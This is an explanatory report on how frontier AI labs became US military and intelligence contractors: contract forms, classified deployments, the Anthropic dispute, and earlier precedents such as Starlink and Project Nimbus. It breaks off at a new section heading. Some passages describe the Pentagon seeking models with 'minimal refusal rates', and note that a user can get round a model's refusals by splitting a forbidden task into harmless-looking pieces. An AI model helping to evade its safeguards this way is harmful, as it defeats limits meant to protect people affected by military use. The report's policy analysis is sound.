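# Governing frontier AI companies once they become national security contractors

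## How do AI companies come to work for the military and intelligence agencies?

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which make Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok respectively. These products run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out a series of tasks on their own as "agents". Since 2024 all four labs have taken on work for the US armed forces or intelligence agencies, which makes them national security contractors, like the makers of aircraft and missiles.

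Governing frontier AI companies means deciding what they may build, what their customers may do with it, and who gets to check. Military work complicates this because the government becomes a customer of firms it might otherwise regulate, and much of what it buys is secret. The main buyer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. It has had two names since September 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order rebranding it the Department of War. Officially changing the name requires an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

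### The buyers

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has done more than any other Pentagon office to bring in the labs. The department created it in 2022 by merging several existing AI efforts, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), and it can sign agreements with companies on its own authority. It also passes models on to the rest of the military. According to CDAO (2025), by July 2025 the combatant commands, which run operations in a given region or domain, could use commercial models through an Army workspace that runs on software from the firm Ask Sage. Other users had models inside the data platforms they used every day, such as Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines battlefield information.

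A military command can also buy directly from an AI company. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to the award record in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*.

The intelligence agencies disclose the least. When Anthropic announced a set of models for national security customers in June 2025, it said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had them, but The Washington Times's (2025) account of the announcement names none. The one agency named since is the National Security Agency, the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency. It was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, before the model's public release, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). If the reports are right, the agency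 was using the model while the administration, including the department's own leaders, was trying to ban the company from government work.

### Direct agreements and supply through partners

A lab can sign an agreement directly with the government, which makes it a prime contractor that may hire other companies as subcontractors. It can also supply its model to a prime contractor or cloud provider that already has the government's business.

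Anthropic began working with defense and intelligence agencies through partners. In November 2024 it joined Palantir, a data analytics company with many military and intelligence customers, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, to offer Claude to these agencies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models*, 2024). AWS supplied the computing, and Palantir supplied the secure environment and the analysts' software in which Claude ran. The partners said in their press release, which TechPowerUp reprinted, that Palantir and AWS were among a limited number of firms with the Pentagon's accreditation for systems that handle secret data.

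OpenAI's models took a similar path through Microsoft. Microsoft's Azure cloud won approval to offer them at the highest classification level months before OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement in June 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. After OpenAI became a for-profit company that fall, it changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could also sell to national security customers through rival clouds, then partnered with AWS, according to a news story on LexisNexis. Google needs a partner less because it has its own cloud business, which gained accreditation for secret data in June 2025.

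A lab that works through a partner does not have to build and accredit a secure environment itself. The partner is also an intermediary between the lab and the model's users, so the lab may have no contract with the agency using the model.

### Other transaction agreements

The best-known direct agreements between the Pentagon and the labs take an unusual legal form. In an ordinary federal purchase, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to obtain "full and open" competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). The agency typically publishes a formal request for proposals, and companies bid. A losing bidder that thinks the agency broke the rules can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, or to the US Court of Federal Claims. Cost accounting standards help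 officials judge whether a price is fair.

An other transaction agreement is a binding contract that escapes most of this. The Pentagon may use one for research, for a prototype, or for production once a prototype has succeeded. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) is a good guide to which rules drop away:

- **Competition.** The 1984 act does not apply. The Pentagon need not issue a formal request and can invite white papers and oral pitches instead, although the law still tells it to use competitive procedures as far as it can.
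- **Pricing.** The cost accounting standards do not apply. Some analysts count this as a benefit, because compliance is expensive and puts off firms that have never worked for the military.
- **Protest.** The Government Accountability Office will mostly hear only complaints that an agency should not have used an other transaction in the first place. The Court of Federal Claims takes cases where the agreement leads toward an ordinary purchase or a production contract. What remains may go to a federal district court.

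Both sides must still follow rules on procurement ethics and national security. The Pentagon values these agreements because they are fast and resemble normal commercial practice. Its other transaction actions rose from 496 in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in 2022. Critics say that many go to large, traditional defense contractors, partly because officials want to avoid the burden of oversight. AI labs fit the official rationale better, since they are the kind of newcomer the Pentagon says it wants. But the agreements are exempt from the rules that create a public record of requests, bids and protest decisions.

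The law sets limits on these agreements. As of December 2024, a prototype agreement above $500 million required a written finding by Pentagon leaders that the work was essential to national security, and notice to Congress. The statute also requires a research or prototype project, so a lab with a finished commercial product to sell needs such a project to use this kind of agreement. Executive orders have pressed the Pentagon to use other transactions more widely, whatever the type of project. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, proposed as one option that Congress widen the statute to match.

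### Clearances, classified networks and government models

A lab with a contract still needs a facility clearance before it can access classified information. This clearance is the government's finding that the company as a whole can safely hold such information. Employees who handle the material also need personal clearances.

The computer systems need approval too. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level" (IL). IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 covers classified data up to the secret level. IL7, a semi-official term, covers the most highly classified systems. A company can have an agreement and still lack this approval. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not answer a reporter's questions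 about whether all eight already had authorization.

These networks often run a government model, a version of a commercial model that the lab has adapted for national security users. Anthropic released its Claude Gov models in June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025), the company developed them from government customers' feedback and expected agencies to use them for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning. OpenAI has ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon currently offers for unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

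Adapting a model for these users usually means making it refuse fewer requests. A question about the weak points of a foreign missile may look like misuse from a member of the public but be routine for a military analyst. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported on documents in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. Both the Pentagon and OpenAI responded that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

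### How each lab came to seek the work

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" by name. The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new policy still prohibited users from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example, but it dropped the general ban on military use, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. OpenAI's spokesperson initially said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. A later statement cited OpenAI's existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. In the version that Army Technology printed, the company said it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects.

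Experts consulted by The Intercept thought OpenAI had weakened its position. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that the new policy emphasized legality over safety, since much weapons development and warfare is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought that banning only weapons left OpenAI free to support the infrastructure around them, and she called it disingenuous to treat the two as separate. The critics have the stronger argument about the scope of the change, because an exemption for defensive cybersecurity would have covered the DARPA project, but OpenAI dropped the whole prohibited category. In June 2025, an OpenAI official still told Breaking Defense that company policy prohibited the development or use of weapons, the same week that OpenAI accepted an award for prototypes with "warfighting" uses.

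Anthropic kept its general usage policy and wrote exceptions to it. In June 2024, it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The partnership with Palantir followed that November. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing an unnamed source, that by October 2025 Anthropic was planning to let customers like the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov as long as a human stayed in the loop. Until then, they had used Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. The source said the models had become more capable and reliable. Publicly, Anthropic has justified its defense work by arguing that democracies need to keep a technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse of AI.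 It also presents its safety testing and strict usage policies as qualifications for the work.

In 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 pledge not to use its AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, the executives who announced the new principles, argued, much as Anthropic did, that democracies should lead in AI.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, entered the market in July 2025. On the day of its first Pentagon award it launched a product line called Grok for Government and said that any federal agency could now order from it through the government's central purchasing schedule. The timing attracted criticism. An update had just led Grok to produce a stream of racist and antisemitic comments, in one of which it referred to itself as "MechaHitler", as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, recalled. Musk had also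 spent months in the White House cutting federal spending, and had then fallen out with Trump, who threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

### The 2025 awards and what they pay

OpenAI received its award on June 16, 2025, and the other three labs followed on July 14. All four signed prototype other transaction agreements with a ceiling of $200 million, the most the government may pay. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily notice of awards, lists the three July recipients as Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company that is evidently the entity through which xAI contracts. On the same terms, each company would develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" by July 2026, and the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at the outset. That obligation, the amount the government legally committed to pay, was about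 one percent of the ceiling.

As of March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had still obligated only $2.0 million to OpenAI, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal award data. Cyber Command's small training agreement was worth more. Breaking Defense had expected the rest of the money to follow fairly quickly, because OpenAI's agreement was due to end within about a year, whereas other big Pentagon technology contracts can run for a decade. By March 31, the Pentagon had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised the agreement's potential value by one dollar. Anthropic's entry, in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, listed the same $2.0 million when it was last updated in August 2025. Each entry covers a single agreement, so it would not include payments under other contracts or through partners such as Palantir.

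Even the full ceiling would be a small sum for these companies. Breaking Defense calculated in June 2025 that it equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI then claimed, and that the money actually obligated equaled 0.02 percent. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, the ceiling equaled roughly 0.06 percent. Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), and within a week it had a similar offer for Claude (GSA, 2025, separate release).

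Companies that sell the government a product for a dollar do so partly in the hope of later business. The Pentagon was asking Congress for billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems when it made these awards. OpenAI announced an initiative called "OpenAI for Government" alongside its contract, and Breaking Defense read this as a sign that the company expected more business. These contracts can also help win corporate customers, who often treat high-stakes government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable, according to the story on LexisNexis. OpenAI (2025), by contrast, said it aimed to help public servants cut down on red tape and paperwork.

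The agreements also bring the labs knowledge and access. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. Under the contracts, the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would advise the CDAO on strategy, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of coming models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, said the documents showed far closer integration between the labs and the military than outsiders had understood. The Pentagon reasoned in the contracts that the labs know best what the next generation of models will do and can help it "avoid strategic surprise". That is plausible, but a company still has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products.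 Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised this objection and called for independent assessment.

### Classified work in 2026

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies whose models the Pentagon had built into its classified work, through Palantir. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model there, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow.

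The arrangement broke down within weeks. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not agree to a new deal for classified networks without bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a supplier from national security systems. Meanwhile, it made deals with Anthropic's competitors. News of a classified agreement with xAI came on February 23, 2026, and OpenAI reportedly completed its own on February 27. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company asked the Pentagon to make the arrangement available to other labs too.

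On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The eight are SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google train their own frontier models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly supply cloud infrastructure, and NVIDIA makes the chips that most AI runs on. Reflection is a startup backed by NVIDIA. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts. The Pentagon gave no dates for deployment and did not say how much, if anything, it was paying.

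Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the expansion, saying it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that the new direction was "long overdue". Kahn said that much of the department's work is paperwork, and that people who can compare several models learn sooner that they do not all work the same way. Kahn also wanted the Pentagon to train its users against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine.

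Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was more critical in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms, and she suspected that it was using the new suppliers to press Anthropic into dropping its limits. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Kahn's argument for variety does not explain that choice, since outsiders have no public Reflection model to compare with others.

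By September 2026 the position of the four labs was as follows.

| Company | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Available since December 2025 | Agreement announced May 2026 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Available since August 2026 | Agreement February 2026; in use in Maven |
| SpaceX/xAI (Grok) | Available since August 2026 | Agreement February 2026; in use in Maven |
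| Anthropic (Claude) | Planned, then dropped | First in use, through Palantir; about 90 percent of the work moved to other suppliers |

The 90 percent figure comes from Michael, who told reporters that the Pentagon would finish the move by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He offered no measurements, and he publicly led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

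Some users were less impressed, at least with the unclassified tools. The Pentagon had said in May that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. One official with access told Vincent that the portal did not let them build agents or connect the models to their email. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the same official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

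## What happened when earlier technology firms took this work?

Technology companies worked for security agencies long before AI labs did, and several of those relationships led to court cases or news coverage. Telephone carriers, cloud providers and a satellite operator had to decide, as labs do now, how much they wanted to know about what their customers were doing. Some found that they could do little about it.

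### Telephone companies and warrantless wiretapping

Federal law generally requires the government to get a warrant before it monitors Americans' communications for intelligence purposes. In 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to wiretap without one, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's page on a later lawsuit, *Amnesty v. Clapper*. The agency needed help from the private companies that owned the cables and switches carrying the traffic. Customers later accused AT&T and other carriers of giving the agency access.

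The program stayed secret for four years, until The New York Times revealed it in December 2005. Soon afterward Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They described a room in an AT&T building in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. EFF sued AT&T in 2006 on behalf of the company's customers. At first the case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, went well for EFF, which won an early ruling in the district court and thought the appeals court hearing in August 2007 had gone well too.

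The appeals court never ruled on that argument, because in July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave the companies retroactive immunity. The Bush administration and the carriers had urged Congress to pass it. The Attorney General could now have a lawsuit dismissed by sending the court a certification. According to EFF, the government could certify in secret that the surveillance had not occurred, that it was legal, or that the president had authorized it. A carrier could escape a suit without a judge deciding whether it had broken the law.

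The Attorney General filed the certification in September 2008, and a federal judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar suits the following June. An appeals court upheld the dismissal. In October 2012 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the challenge, ending 33 lawsuits against phone companies, eWeek reported.

Supporters of immunity argued that the carriers had acted in good faith on official assurances, and that companies facing huge damages would hesitate to help in the next emergency. Immunity also spared the carriers the expense of a trial. But the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* notes that, without the act, the courts might have had to address wider legal questions, such as whether presidents have an inherent power to wiretap, as Bush claimed, and how far the government could use the state secrets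 privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court.

The good-faith argument has some force, since the carriers could not easily check legal reasoning that the government kept classified. But they were among the few outsiders who knew about the program and could have insisted on a warrant. Carriers could also refuse. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, a regional carrier, had turned down the agency's request for call records. After 2008, a company in the same position had less reason to refuse, because Congress had shown that it might excuse firms that complied.

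Suing the government instead was no easier. EFF sued the NSA and government officials in a new case, *Jewel v. NSA*. The ACLU challenged the 2008 act, which had also ratified and expanded the wiretapping. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed the ACLU's suit because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them. The program's secrecy made this very hard to prove.

### Fights over who gets the contract

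Palantir, which later brought Claude into classified work, had to sue the Army in 2016 for a chance to compete. The Army wanted a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the next version of its Distributed Common Ground System, its main system for processing intelligence and weather data from many kinds of sensors. The Army planned to pay for new development, but Palantir already sold a commercial product that it believed could do the job.

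Palantir relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which tells agencies to use commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". It first protested to the Government Accountability Office and lost, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Litigation Forecast 2019*. It then went to the US Court of Federal Claims, where the judge agreed in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016) that the Army had never properly determined whether a commercial product would meet its needs, and issued an injunction against the purchase. A unanimous Federal Circuit panel affirmed the decision in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

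Palantir won a procedural right that obliged the Army to investigate what was on sale, including products it could modify, but not to buy any of them. This left lawyers unsure how much the case mattered. Schooner asked in the subtitle of *Commercial Products and Services* whether the ruling had raised the bar for market research or was "much ado about nothing", and thought it did seem to give new urgency to an old requirement. The Army did choose Palantir in 2019 to supply a version of the system.

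The ruling should help firms with finished products, including the labs. But the labs might find it hard to repeat what Palantir did, because the Pentagon has mostly bought from them directly through other transaction agreements, which a rejected company has fewer ways to protest.

The fight over the Pentagon's cloud computing was larger and ended less clearly. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, would have supplied commercial cloud services to the whole department, on classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon asked for bids in July 2018, according to *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It planned to give one company a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion.

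Rivals had strong reason to contest such a large contract because only one company would win it. Complaints delayed the decision until 2019, when the Pentagon picked Microsoft and Amazon sued. Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract* recounts that a judge ordered a halt to the work in 2020. Amazon's most serious allegation was that President Trump had pressed the Pentagon, in public and in private, to choose Microsoft because he disliked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The Pentagon strongly denied this, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

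The claim never went to trial. In spring 2021 the Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss Amazon's case, and about two months later, on July 6, the Pentagon canceled the contract. It cited "evolving requirements", a better understanding of cloud computing and advances in the industry. PilieroMazza, a law firm that advises contractors, drew attention to the timing. The official explanation may be partly true, since the plan was three years old, but the cancellation also spared the government a long inquiry into what Trump had said and to whom.

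The Pentagon avoided a repeat of that fight in 2022 by awarding the successor contract, the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to four companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. All four were also among the eight companies in the classified AI agreements of May 2026. Spreading the work reduces the incentive to sue and gives the buyer alternatives when a supplier objects to its terms. It does less to settle the question Amazon originally raised, whether a president's opinion of a company's owner can decide who gets the work.

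### The Army's headset

Most of these disputes concerned products that worked, but the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a combat version of Microsoft's HoloLens headset, had more basic problems. The headset projects maps, sensor images and other information into a soldier's view. On March 31, 2021, the Army announced it was moving IVAS from rapid prototyping to production and gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Janes, a defense publication, reported that the Army hoped to equip the first unit by that September.

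Some Microsoft employees had already objected to the project on ethical grounds, but complaints from the soldiers who wore the headset did it the most damage. According to the Congressional Research Service, they reported eyestrain and nausea, and some users of commercial headsets have similar symptoms. Microsoft redesigned the display and narrowed its field of view from 70 degrees to 60. The Army then asked Congress for $255 million to buy 3,162 of the new version in fiscal year 2025, or about $81,000 each. Congress had meanwhile blocked parts of the program, according to Data Center Dynamics.

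In February 2025, Microsoft asked to hand the contract to Anduril, a newer company that builds drones and other weapons. The Army approved the transfer on April 10, and Microsoft stayed on as the preferred cloud provider. An Anduril executive said the company did not plan to make any more of the headsets and would compete for the Army's next headset program, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril gets green light from Army to take over Microsoft's IVAS project*. The Army canceled an operational assessment due in April. It does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

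The case is relevant to the labs because their prototype agreements allow the same move into production. The Army agreed to a very large contract ceiling before it had a headset that soldiers could wear for long. Its checks eventually worked, in that soldiers tried the product and complained, and Congress had enough information to withhold money. But four years passed between the production contract and the transfer.

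### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became vital to Ukraine's forces after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, as Ukraine tried to retake territory, Elon Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, a strategic region north of the Black Sea. Reuters reported this in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order (*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, carried by Deccan Herald, 2025).

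Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that troops immediately lost communications, surveillance drones went dark, and long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim had difficulty hitting their targets. The account relies on unnamed sources and came out almost three years later. If it is right, one executive changed the course of a military operation, at least locally, without any government having asked him to.

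The Starlink episode in Ukraine is a strong example for defense officials who want suppliers to give up control over how the military uses their products. It is a weaker argument against usage restrictions, because both sides can read a restriction before they sign, whereas Musk reportedly gave his order in the middle of an offensive. A contract could ban sudden cutoffs and still limit what the customer may do. The Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023 but did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include such a ban.

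### Project Nimbus

Israel made sure that its cloud suppliers could not do what Musk reportedly did. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. The initial term is seven years, which Israel can extend to a total of up to 23.

Google knew it was giving up a good deal of control. In December 2020, before it won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The lawyer added that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue over forbidden uses, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control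 How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), an internal risk report a month later predicted that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service and could not restrict what the Defense Ministry or the security agency moved onto it.

Google also asked for outside advice on its contract with Israel but followed little of it. Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy, recommended keeping AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military. It also wanted the contract to include Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, which the company made after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video. Israel did not add the pledge, and its Defense Ministry got access to the full set of AI tools.

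Google expected its Israeli contract to bring in $1.26 billion over seven years, including $525 million from the Defense Ministry, according to *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a New York Times story published by Deccan Herald. That is about $180 million a year, a modest sum equal to 0.07 percent of the company's 2021 sales. But Google Cloud was well behind Amazon and Microsoft, and the contract helped it show military customers that it was open to their business.

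The uses permitted by the final contract are still partly in dispute. Google has said repeatedly that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. However, according to an Israeli government overview of the deal, which The Intercept found on a public contracting website, only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies. Israel keeps those terms confidential, and Google's spokesperson would not discuss them, repeating that nothing had changed.

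In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract with Google and Amazon. According to the +972 article, the companies face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they suspend or restrict the service, even if Israel breaches the companies' policies. Israel may use any service it likes as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms resemble the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon has sought from the labs, because the customer's own law is almost the only limit.

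These accounts conflict on whether Google had the right to suspend customers who broke its rules. Documents seen by The New York Times indicated that it did. The leaked contract is probably better evidence, because it is the final text and because an Israeli Finance Ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the tender did not allow the companies to end the service. The accounts could both be true if the right to suspend applies only to breaches of the adjusted terms, which nobody outside the deal has read.

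The leaked documents also cover cases where prosecutors in another country order Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbid them to tell Israel. The companies must then send Israel a small payment based on that country's telephone code, such as 3,900 shekels for an Italian order (+39) or 1,000 for an American one (+1). If even identifying the country would reveal too much, they pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), and Israel learns only that some country has the data.

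Former US prosecutors told The Guardian that such signals could violate American secrecy orders. Other experts thought they were a clever way to keep to the letter of the law. Google called it "absurd" to suggest it was involved in anything illegal, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality obligations. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent a payment. Israel's Finance Ministry called the claim that it compels companies to break the law "baseless".

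Secrecy also limits what Google's own managers can know. According to The Intercept, the company agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would train with Israeli agencies and receive information they could not share with the rest of Google. An AI lab with cleared staff may have much the same problem, since the few employees who understand how the customer uses the lab's models may not be allowed to tell the people who set company policy.

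Reports of how Israel used the service came late and from outside the companies. On November 16, 2026, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had transferred 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center in early 2024. The story drew on leaked documents and military sources, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The military allegedly used Amazon's facial recognition technology to analyze the photographs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. If so, Amazon supplied the analysis as well as the storage. A year earlier, the company had said it did not "have visibility" into its customers' workloads.

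### Microsoft's withdrawal of services

Microsoft lost the Nimbus contract, reportedly in part because Google and Amazon were willing to accept Israel's conditions. It continued to serve the Israeli military under separate agreements that kept its standard terms in force. Microsoft could therefore still enforce those terms, a power that Google and Amazon had apparently given up under Nimbus.

Microsoft took some time to use it. In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had increased nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. According to Fortune, the AP also reported that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its own targeting systems. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees,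 reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms.

The same statement included a large qualification: Microsoft could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what Israel did on other providers' clouds, and its reviews covered neither.

On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid storing such recordings. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had found evidence of Israel's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the story. Microsoft disabled some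 of the unit's subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The investigators reached this conclusion using only Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. They did not open any of Israel's files, because Microsoft wanted to respect its customers' privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not get. The privacy rule is reasonable, and many customers would leave a cloud provider that read their files, but it also makes a ban on mass surveillance hard to enforce unless somebody leaks information.

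Covington later completed its work without changing its findings, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs deals with security agencies and closer oversight of employees with security clearances in some countries. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that nobody had examined what the military had stored. The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, where the Nimbus terms would make another cutoff much harder.

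### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases by what the supplier could see and do, who exposed the problem, and whether the law changed afterward.

| Case | Could the supplier see the use? | Could it stop the use? | Who exposed the problem? | Did a law change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone carriers | In part | Yes, by refusing access | The New York Times and a former technician | Yes, to protect the carriers and expand the surveillance |
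| Palantir and the Army | Not at issue | Not at issue | Palantir, in court | No; judges enforced a 1994 act |
| JEDI | Not at issue | Not at issue | Amazon, in court | No |
| Army headset | Not at issue | Not at issue | Soldiers and Army testers | No; Congress held back money |
| Starlink | Roughly, by area | Yes, at once | Reuters, from unnamed sources | None known |
| Nimbus | Very little | Apparently not | Journalists, from leaks | None known |
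| Microsoft in Israel | Only through its own records | Yes, on its own cloud | The Guardian | No; Microsoft revised its policies |

Companies were good at exposing unfair treatment of themselves. Palantir and Amazon had money at stake and a court that would hear them. When the people at risk were outsiders, such as phone customers or Palestinians under surveillance, the facts came from journalists and their sources, and suppliers either did not know the facts or did not disclose them. The one clear change in the law came after such a disclosure and left the people who had sued worse off.

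Cloud storage holds a recording regardless of its content, but an AI model has to process the content of a request to answer it. A lab can therefore train the model to refuse some tasks, and the model can still refuse them on a classified network where no lab employee can see the requests. Microsoft and Google had no comparable safeguard for stored files. The safeguard is unreliable because a model usually cannot verify who is asking or why, and a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The customer can also negotiate it away, as the Pentagon's interest in "minimal refusal rates" suggests.

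An AI lab may find it harder to cut off a model than SpaceX would to cut off Starlink. SpaceX controls its satellites, so it could end coverage remotely from California. A model on a classified network may run in a data center owned by a cloud company or the government, and the lab might need the owner's cooperation to remove it. But the customer can switch suppliers fairly easily, as the Pentagon did when it moved most of its classified work away from Claude.

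Faults in an AI model are also harder to notice than faults in a headset. A soldier knows at once when a headset causes nausea, and other soldiers who try it can report the same problem. An analyst who gets a fluent but mistaken summary of an intercepted conversation may never discover the error, particularly if the model was used because nobody had time to read the original.

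## What do the contracts let the government do with the models?

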